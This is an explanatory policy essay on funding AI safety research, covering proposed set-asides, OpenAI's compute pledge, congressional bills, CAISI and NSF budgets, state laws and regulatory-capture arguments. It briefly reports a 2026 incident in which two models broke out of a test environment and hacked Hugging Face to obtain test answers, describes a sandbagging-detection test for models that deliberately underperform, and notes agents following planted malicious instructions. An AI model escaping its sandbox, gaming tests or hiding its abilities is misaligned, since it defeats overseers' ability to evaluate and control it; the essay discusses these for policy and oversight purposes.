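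## Proposed AI safety set-asides and what they would be a share of

NIH negotiated Bridge2AI's ethics money award by award and never promised a total, but people who want money reserved for AI safety research usually start by proposing a total or a percentage. They use "AI safety research" to mean, roughly, work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, testing what the systems can do, and limiting the damage when they fail or someone misuses them. The proposals, none of which is law, range from prizes for solving particular problems to 1 percent of GDP.

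### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known number comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

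"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that developers can make AI more capable by using more computing power, but that safety problems need dedicated research and probably won't go away as systems improve. It estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time.

These are reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why the share should be a third. The only explanation given for the size is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That description is loose, since the rule would leave twice as much for everything else. The number reflects a view that making AI safe deserves roughly the same effort as making it powerful. If papers are any guide to spending, safety funding would have to increase by between 11 and 33 times.

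The proposal also counts many kinds of research. Besides work on controlling advanced AI, Bengio and colleagues include research on bias, on how systems behave in unfamiliar situations, on risks to society and on defenses against AI-enabled attacks. A company could get much closer to a third under this definition than under one limited to loss of control.

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, endorsed the same fraction. In their first statement, from a meeting in England in October 2023, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion. The meeting's conveners, Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, also co-wrote the paper, so this is not independent support. In a later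 statement, from Venice in September 2024, participants called for global research funds that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's AI research spending, but did not specify the fraction.

Others have asked for much less. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, suggested that US agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds into reliability and security work, which they could do without a new law. But Kraprayoon thought the full plan needed money from Congress, partly because a program that Congress has named is more likely to survive staff changes. The Energy Department's ELSI grants show the danger of relying on a promise.

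### Fixed sums and the break-even test

A fixed sum avoids arguments over what the set-aside should be a share of. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine machine learning with explicit rules and logic, for uses where failure is dangerous. The institute argues that the most versatile kinds of machine learning are not becoming reliable enough for such uses. At $300 million a year, the program would be substantial, but it would depend on one technical approach. If the results were disappointing, officials would have to redirect the money or keep funding the approach anyway.

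*Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, a March 2026 study by the nonprofit research organization RAND, examined a larger investment of $10 billion, about three times what the government spent on all AI research outside defense in fiscal 2025. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the study used break-even analysis to test whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An October 2025 RAND report applied similar reasoning to different ways of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks.

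Break-even analysis is useful when nobody can estimate how well a program will work. The analyst starts with the cost and works out how effective the program would have to be to repay it. In the simplest case, with a single possible disaster:

required fall in probability = cost of the research ÷ cost of the disaster

To break even, $10 billion of research must make a $1 trillion disaster one percentage point less likely, or a $10 trillion disaster a tenth of a percentage point less likely. A fuller model would add other benefits, such as hospitals adopting useful AI sooner because they trust it, and would discount harms far in the future.

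The research needs a much smaller effect to justify its cost once deaths are included. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. A $10 billion budget is about $29 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, so the research would pay for itself if it cut each person's risk of dying by three in a million.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, uses the same valuation to justify far more spending. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year might be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases the paper models, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. One percent of US GDP is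 roughly $300 billion, about 90 times the annual federal budget for non-defense AI research.

These calculations give good reason to think that $10 billion is not obviously extravagant. They are much less useful for choosing between $10 billion and $100 billion, since that depends on what the additional spending would achieve. They can also obscure the fact that research has no benefit unless someone uses it, however large the potential disaster. If there is a one in ten chance that developers or regulators will act on the results, the research has to be ten times as effective when they do to justify the same spending.

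### Two bills in Congress

Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, S. 3336, on December 3, 2025. It would require the secretary of homeland security to run prize competitions in interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer) and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave).

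Matheny, as head of RAND, recommended prizes for this kind of work to the House science committee in June 2023. He warned that a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. A prize lets the government pay only for results, but someone has to define success beforehand. This is easier for robustness, where judges can let attackers try to break a defense, than for interpretability, where researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an explanation of a model is correct. Entrants also have to pay for their work before they win anything, which favors people who already have money and computers.

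The Senate referred the bill to its homeland security committee. The legislative record in AIP's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's introduction, and in the summer of 2026 supporters were still asking Congress to pass it.

Representative Kevin Kiley introduced H.R. 6402 in the House on the same day. According to Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation, the bill directs the National Academy of Sciences to write guiding principles for AI research and then design a grant program for safer AI. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the academy would have to send Congress a proposal with a budget, a timeline and a process for making awards. The site lists no progress since the bill was introduced. Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

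Kiley's bill is the closest of these proposals to a needs-based budget, because experts would design the program before Congress decided what to spend. Congress would still decide whether to provide the money, as it did with the Office of AIDS Research. Congress.wiki also notes that companies could have too much say in the principles, and that the grants might duplicate existing federal programs.

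### How much of the money Congress controls

The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A set-aside of 5 percent, the genome project's share, would be about $165 million of the federal spending or more than $5.4 billion of the private investment. A set-aside of one third would be about $1.1 billion of the federal spending or more than $36 billion of the private investment.

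| Base | Total | 5 percent | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal non-defense AI research, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | $165 million | $1.1 billion |
| US private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | $5.5 billion | $36 billion |
| Both | $112 billion | $5.6 billion | $37 billion |

Federal research funding is about 3 percent of the combined total, so a law that reserved a third of that funding for safety would affect about 1 percent of the total. Five percent of private investment would be more than the entire federal budget for this research.

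The comparison is rough. Private investment pays for salespeople, offices and the computers that serve customers as well as research. But the private figure also leaves out much of what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on AI research from their own revenue. Even if only a tenth of the $109 billion went to research, more than three quarters of the combined base would still be private.

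Watson's set-aside, by contrast, was a percentage of the whole US genome effort, because that effort was publicly funded. Congress could also have had a larger AI research budget from which to set money aside. In 2021 a national commission recommended that federal non-defense spending on AI research reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025 and $32 billion by fiscal 2026. A third of $32 billion would be almost $11 billion, ten times what the same rule would have produced in 2025.

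A small public set-aside could still matter if it paid for work that companies neglect. CSIS argues that public research mostly starts new ideas while private research develops them into products, and it cites interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as research with little short-term return for any one company. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates for AI regulation, makes a similar case in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*. The paper responds to a July 2026 incident in which, according to OpenAI, two models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. The group argues that competition leads companies to put new capabilities ahead of research that would prevent such behavior, and that charities can't fill the gap. It wants Congress to fund the research and to pass S. 3336 as a first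 step.

This is a reasonable argument for public money, but the incident is weaker evidence for it than it seems. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid an embarrassing break-in, so the failure might be better evidence that the problem is hard than that companies don't care about it. Public researchers would face the same difficulty with less access to the models.

The most obvious federal program for a percentage set-aside is the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI in scientific research. The White House announced it in November 2025 without a budget and later pledged $5 billion. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) lists research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities as uses for the money. Safety research could perhaps win some of the awards, but nothing on the list reserves money for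 it. Five percent of the $5 billion would be $250 million, and a third would be about $1.7 billion.

The Genesis Mission also shows how hard the base could be to define. Its money comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and the White House expects total federal research funding to fall. Some of the money may therefore already be in the AI research total, so adding $5 billion to $3.3 billion could count it twice. Officials would also have to decide whether a chemistry project that uses AI counts as AI research. Including such projects could increase the safety budget just because chemists changed their methods, while excluding them could let agencies keep most of the mission outside the rule.

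### OpenAI's 20 percent

Companies can also reserve resources themselves. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligence over four years. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites this promise as an early example of such a commitment. A share of computing power can be more useful to researchers than a share of cash, because experiments on the largest models need chips that the rest of the company also wants.

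OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 computing power, not a fifth of whatever it might own later, which made the promise less generous than many people assumed. If its computing power had doubled every year, that fifth would have been only 1.25 percent of the total four years later. The promise also didn't set yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have left most of it until the final year without breaking its word.

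OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to do the work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

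When US senators asked about the promise that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which was about superintelligence alignment. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could count work on making its current products behave well, which it needed to do anyway. The company may have spent the full amount on safety in this wider sense, but it did not publish the figures outsiders would need to check.

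A poor result under a voluntary pledge is weak evidence of how a legal requirement would work. But a law could easily repeat this pledge's weaknesses, which were that outsiders couldn't measure the base and the company could widen the purpose afterward.

### Who gives up the computing power

Bengio and colleagues' proposal covers companies, but a legislature can't reserve part of a company's budget as it can part of an appropriation, so it would have to regulate or tax. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers. Gan also notes that Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

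Gan asks where the extra computing power should come from. The model starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Safety therefore makes up about 9 percent of the company's research computing power, which is a more natural base for the one-third proposal than its total computing power.

It could reach a third in very different ways. If customers keep their 45 percent, safety gets about 18 percent and capability research falls to about 37 percent. In Gan's main scenario, the speed of capability research varies with the square root of its share of computing power, other things equal:

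√(36.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.86

So capability research would run about 14 percent slower. If the other company instead keeps capability research at 50 percent, safety needs 25 percent, which leaves 25 percent for customers. That company complies with the same rule by serving fewer people, without slowing its AI development.

Gan finds that whether a company should take the safety share of computing power from customers or from capability research depends on what happens when that research is finished. If the company can quickly give customers the computing power this frees, they lose a lot from delay, so taking the safety share from them now does less harm. If it can't, slowing capability research does less harm and also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. In the main scenario, the better choice changes at the point where customers would end up with about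 64 percent of the computing power.

In a scenario where going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers and using it early cuts the chance to 51 percent. Gan derives these numbers from assumed risks and doesn't present them as forecasts, so they aren't evidence that a safety share would work that well. The more useful result for set-asides is that a constant share, fixed before anyone knows how safety research works, does almost as well as one chosen with that knowledge. An important exception is when safety research also makes AI more capable.

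### What counts as safety research

That exception is common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the most successful products of alignment research. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the technique in 2017, partly to make AI follow human intentions. It later helped turn language models that gave rambling answers and didn't follow instructions into ChatGPT. A company that spends heavily on this technique today is making its models both safer and easier to sell.

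Robustness has the same double use, since a car that recognizes a stop sign in heavy snow is both safer and a better product. Engineers can use interpretability tools to detect that a model is deceiving its users or to find ways to make it faster. Kraprayoon's list of priorities includes protecting AI models from theft, which helps national security but also secures a company's most valuable property.

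How much a percentage set-aside requires depends heavily on which research counts as safety. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of NSF's AI funding, found that about 6 percent went to robustness, about 2 percent each to interpretability and fairness, and about 5 percent, up from a smaller share, to methods that protect privacy. If NSF had to spend 5 percent of its AI funding on safety, it would meet the target if only robustness counted but miss it by more than half if only interpretability did. If all four categories counted and no grant fell into two of them, the total would be about 15 percent, so NSF could claim three times the required amount without funding any new projects.

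Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition, with dimensions of responsible AI that include "validity and reliability," which covers how well a system accomplishes its task. That breadth suits a survey of what responsible developers should care about, but it would make the definition close to useless for a spending rule, because nearly every improvement to a product helps it accomplish its task.

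AI projects would be harder to audit than the mislabeled nanotechnology ones, because a researcher can honestly describe the same experiment as a safety project in one application and a performance project in another. Gan points out that outsiders can count chips and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder.

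One possible test is whether a company would have paid for the work anyway. Kraprayoon argues that companies will fix failures that cost them customers, such as a rude chatbot, but will probably neglect basic research on unexpected abilities, defenses against foreign governments, and accidents caused by interactions among many AI agents. A funder could give priority to such topics and exclude general improvements in accuracy. It would have to revise its list of topics often, since a neglected problem can become commercially urgent within months. Naming every project that counts toward the share would help outsiders check whether the projects are labeled correctly.

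### The case against a reserved share

Some people who want safer AI would prefer not to have a set-aside, mainly because they think safety should be part of all AI research. If a separate office has the safety money, everyone else may decide that safety is that office's job. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis recommends that NSF consider trustworthiness in every application for an AI grant, which would influence far more research than a 5 percent program could. Ethicists in federally funded AI consortia often waited in office hours for questions that didn't come, which suggests the worry is justified.

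However, a requirement to consider safety is easy to satisfy with a paragraph, and it doesn't fund anyone to spend five years on a problem that no product team needs solved. NSF could impose the requirement and also fund dedicated safety programs, which the same analysis recommends. The integration argument is strong against a set-aside that replaces attention to safety elsewhere, but fairly weak against one that adds to it.

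The danger of relabeling is harder to dismiss because it grows with the size of the share. An agency told to raise safety spending from 2 percent to 5 percent might find enough good new projects. If it had to reach a third within a year, it would be very tempted to reclassify work it already funded, and it might have little choice, because there may not be enough trained researchers to spend the money well. Raising the share over several years, as the genome project planned to do on a small scale, would reduce the pressure to relabel.

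A set-aside could also make AI more dangerous if much of the money went to work that mainly made AI more capable. Supporters can reply that companies will do the profitable part of this work anyway, so public funding does little to speed up development. That reply is plausible for research close to a product but less reassuring for basic research, where supporters say public money is most needed and where it is hardest to predict who will benefit.

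Finally, reserving a percentage of a fixed federal budget for safety takes grants away from other AI researchers, including those working on medicine or climate models. Agencies are already finding $5 billion for the Genesis Mission while total research funding declines, so a safety share would probably leave some of these researchers worse off. They would then have the same reason as the genome scientists of 1988 to regard the share as a tax, unless they could see that somebody was using the results of the safety research.

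## Who would run an AI safety fund and who would use its results

An AI safety fund will have little influence unless the people running it know which questions are worth asking and some decision-maker needs the answers. Four US agencies could plausibly run the fund: the Commerce Department's AI testing center, the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency and the Energy Department. All four promote AI to some extent, so none would be an independent funder like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

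### CAISI's two jobs

The testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that its new focus included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but CAISI is still the more familiar name.

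CAISI therefore has to look for dangers in AI models while helping the companies that make them. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of a broad AI law by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would put both jobs into statute. The center's purposes would include ensuring continued US leadership in AI research and development, and measuring and reducing national security risks. The reviewers of the nanotechnology program complained about much the same combination in 2009.

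In September 2025, CAISI reported that AI agents using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents using US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. This finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, but an agency that promotes American AI would also be glad to publish it. The center had published tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2024, under its original name. Publishing a damaging finding about an American model that the administration wanted to succeed would be a harder test of its independence.

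The public might never see such a finding. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on what leading models can do. In November, the Associated Press story carried by PBS, and by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division with no permanent leader that no longer published its research. Its staff also reported informally to a White House office.

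There are good reasons to keep some weapons tests secret, and staff who talk to the White House may get more attention for their warnings. But outsiders can't check secret findings. CAISI also has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary who disliked its results could presumably shrink or close it without asking Congress. The ELSI Working Group was in a similar position when Collins vetoed its anthology.

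### A budget of $15 million or $84 million

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is a maximum, whereas a set-aside guarantees a minimum. The genome institute must make at least 5 percent available for ethics research, but NIST could have given CAISI almost nothing and still complied. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) again proposed a maximum for CAISI, this time $15 million, although it gave NIST's quantum research a minimum. Part of CAISI's money would go to grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location, which has more to do with export controls than with how models behave.

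The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's actual budget at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. It reached this figure by estimating how many people CAISI would need for each task the administration's AI Action Plan gave it in July 2025, at about $350,000 per technical employee including overheads. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, running tests and tracking AI progress $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. The rest would pay for managers, support staff, computing and contracts.

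Even with $84 million, CAISI would not be much of a research fund. IFP budgets contracts and grants at 10 percent of staff and overhead costs, and computing at 8 percent, so:

staff and overhead ≈ $84 million ÷ 1.18 ≈ $71 million

That leaves about $7 million a year for contracts and grants. A set-aside of 5 percent of federal non-defense AI research would be more than twenty times as large, and CAISI would need many new staff just to award it sensibly.

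IFP consulted organizations that evaluate AI models, some of which might hope for contracts from a bigger CAISI. But it published its calculations, so anyone can change the assumptions. Its comparison with Britain is less convincing. IFP says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same fraction of its government budget to AI testing as the UK does. That is about 0.012 percent of the roughly $7 trillion federal budget. The same fraction of British public spending would be about £160 million a year, more than the UK institute's entire initial funding of £100 million.

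The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a more ambitious center, with 40 to 60 percent of its staff in technical research. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The plan includes computers secure enough to protect a company's model from theft by a foreign government.

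Congress has not settled on a figure either. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. An authorization permits spending but does not provide the money. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

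| Proposal or budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Actual budget, including the loan | About $15 million |
| House committee's proposal, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited center | $26 million |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center | $84 million |
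| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' estimate for an enlarged center | $67–155 million |

The full House had apparently not voted on the bill by early December. Like Hassan's and Kiley's bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, but a unanimous committee vote suggests that partisan disagreement is not the main obstacle. The law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would probably do less to stop an administration from leaving the center without a director or keeping its findings secret.

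### Three larger agencies

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is better at giving out grants. Its outside reviewers can judge both computer science and social science, and its grantees publish their results. In 2023 it started a $20 million program on safe machine learning, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. It dealt sensibly with the problem of labeling by excluding projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance. NSF promotes AI research but has no AI models of its own to defend.

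NSF's weakness is its budget. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reports that the president asked Congress to cut NSF by nearly 55 percent and close its directorate for the social and behavioral sciences. The House bill would cut NSF by 20 percent, to $7.0 billion, and takes no position on the directorate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $8.8 billion for NSF, about what it has now. If Congress closed the directorate, NSF would have few people left who could judge research on AI's effects on work or schools. A safety share would also be easy to cut in an agency losing half its money, unless a statute protected it.

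DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on explaining AI decisions and resisting attempts to fool AI systems since the 2010s. The AI Action Plan recommended that it lead a new program with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, robustness and AI control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm). DARPA can start work quickly because it hires program managers for a few years and gives them a lot of freedom. The military is a ready user of its results because it needs weapons that work as intended. But DARPA's purpose is military advantage, so it might fund research on whether an enemy can fool a drone's software but not on whether anyone should build the drone. A state regulator also could not use its classified results.

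The Energy Department has supercomputers and weapons scientists who can tell whether a model's advice about a nuclear device is dangerous. IFP expects CAISI to need such help for some of its tests. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the department evaluate the most advanced models before release. But the department also leads the Genesis Mission, so it is heavily committed to promoting AI. It also has a poor record with risk research. It ended its ELSI grants, and the Atomic Energy Commission, one of its predecessors, tried to hide the results of the reactor cooling tests.

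### The UK institute and its Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than CAISI and gives grants to outside researchers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the use of AI, so it is not an independent funder either. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in early 2025, the institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, as Kraus recounts. This suggests that ministers can change what it studies fairly easily. But the institute has strong expertise because it has hired researchers from leading AI companies, and several companies voluntarily let it test their models.

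The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. The project's partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the fund reached about £27 million and the institute announced the first 60 grants. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and some researchers also get computing time.

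The institute published a list of research problems, invited proposals, and had its own staff and outside experts assess them. OpenAI gave £5.6 million and said this gave it no influence over which proposals were chosen. The mix of public and company money resembles the Health Effects Institute's, but a government body makes the choices, not an independent board.

The list of problems reflects what alignment researchers consider important, not a decision that a British regulator has to make. The institute can't order a company to do anything, so the most likely users of the results are the companies that help pay for the work. If a grantee finds a cheap way to make models more honest, OpenAI and Anthropic would have good reasons to adopt it. They would have much less reason to act on evidence that a profitable model was not fit to release.

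### States, Brussels and Washington as users

American states have gone further than Congress in creating duties that research could inform. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

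California and New York officials need to know which tests predict harm in actual use before they can judge whether a framework is any good. Companies can't report incidents they fail to notice, so incident reports depend on monitoring methods. Illinois auditors will need tests that give the same result when different firms run them, or they will mostly be checking paperwork. No state law seems to require anyone to fund this research, and no federal funder has to ask the states what they need. From 2027, California's technology department must advise each year on whether to update the main definitions in the state's law, and research on which models are dangerous could help it decide.

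Congress could also take these users away. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also license private auditors to examine developers' safety practices, and CAISI would analyze their reports. CAISI would then somewhat resemble the nuclear regulator's research office, although its standards would still be voluntary.

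The draft would also create a very difficult research question. Under the draft, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. The risks include killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. No existing test lets an auditor estimate the probability of such an event with much confidence.

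The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose models, and it can require them to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to evaluate the most powerful models with state-of-the-art methods. The office has no formal link to an outside research fund, but it can buy some of the research it needs. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

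The federal government has a testing process too, but few people know how it works. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Participating companies give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The White House finished the testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, when the framework was still secret, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

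The officials who run these tests need good measures of hacking ability, but university researchers can't design a test to meet a standard they can't read. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that government-sponsored research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the process. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but many depend on the Pentagon.

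Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed much broader powers in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

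Officials who could block training would have to judge a model before it existed, so they would need reliable ways to predict its abilities from smaller or partly trained models. They would also need to know what evaluators could learn in 60 days. None of these powers would require a funder to supply that research. Some version of these powers could reach Congress. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September.

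### One test, from grant to audit

Suppose NSF pays a university team to develop a test for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The team asks a model 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and it gets 40 percent right. The team then briefly trains a copy on unrelated, harmless questions, rewarding correct answers, and asks the first 1,000 again. This time the copy gets 70 percent right:

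hidden ability = 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points

The harmless questions taught the copy no dangerous biology, so the original was probably holding back. A company that trusted the first score would badly underestimate what the model could do.

NSF can require the team to report its results, but it can't make a company give the team access to a model. The test involves retraining a copy of the model, which companies let outsiders do only within limits, if at all. A company can refuse, as the owners of the engineered sunflower gene did. The team could still develop its method on a model that anyone can download.

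The team then publishes the test. CAISI could try it on several companies' models, work out how big a gap should cause concern, and issue a voluntary standard. But CAISI has no duty to try the test, or even to read the paper and explain why it did nothing. No one else is required to act at this step either, though most of the later steps depend on it.

If CAISI does issue a standard, California's law becomes relevant because it requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A developer could explain that it prefers another method, but if it includes the test in its framework, it has to run it, because the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks. The state still might not receive an incident report about a bad result, because California's definition of an incident covers some kinds of deception by a model,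 but not deception in a test designed to bring it out.

In 2028 an auditor reviews the company under the Illinois law. If the audit checks whether the company follows its framework, it will cover the sandbagging test only if the company chose to put that test in its framework. The company could therefore pass with a model that hides its abilities, even though taxpayers had already paid for a way to detect this.

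The missing step would matter less in Europe. The AI Office could argue that a company ignoring a well-established test was not using state-of-the-art methods, even if no one had turned the test into a standard. The company might disagree, but the office would have a legal basis for raising the question.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some people would rather keep research and regulation apart, because they think a strong link would slow AI development and favor the biggest companies. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025.

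Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, they would take 1 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million a year, but 10 percent at one that brings in $50 million. New York avoids most of this problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's waiting period could even burden the leading companies most, since they are the most likely to have a much stronger model to wait for.

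The objection about speed is stronger. Standards often take years to write, while AI companies release new models every few months. A rule that specified one sandbagging test could soon be out of date, and companies might train their models to pass that test. Researchers might also spend too long refining it, much as reactor researchers concentrated on large pipe breaks. A rule that sets a limit without specifying the method, like the NRC's 1988 rule, partly avoids these problems. The 1988 rule also loosened requirements, so a close link to research does not always mean heavier regulation.

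Sacks's charge is most persuasive when applied to who designs the tests. The leading companies have the models, the computers and many of the specialists, and IFP points out that competition makes them keep much of what they know secret. If Congress let officials block training but gave them no research of their own, those officials would have to rely on tests from the companies they were regulating, probably the largest ones. The charge is therefore a good argument for publicly funded tests, but a fairly weak one against using them in regulation.

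It is also a reason for caution about the EPIC Act, which IFP supports. The bill would create a foundation through which companies and charities could help pay for NIST's work, including CAISI's. Some donors could be companies whose models CAISI tests.

Congress could instead begin with a duty to respond, like the one mining law places on the labor secretary. CAISI would have to adopt a publicly funded test, try it out, or explain publicly why it would do neither, all within a fixed time. This would not delay any company's model or cost small developers anything, but the administration would have to let CAISI publish again.
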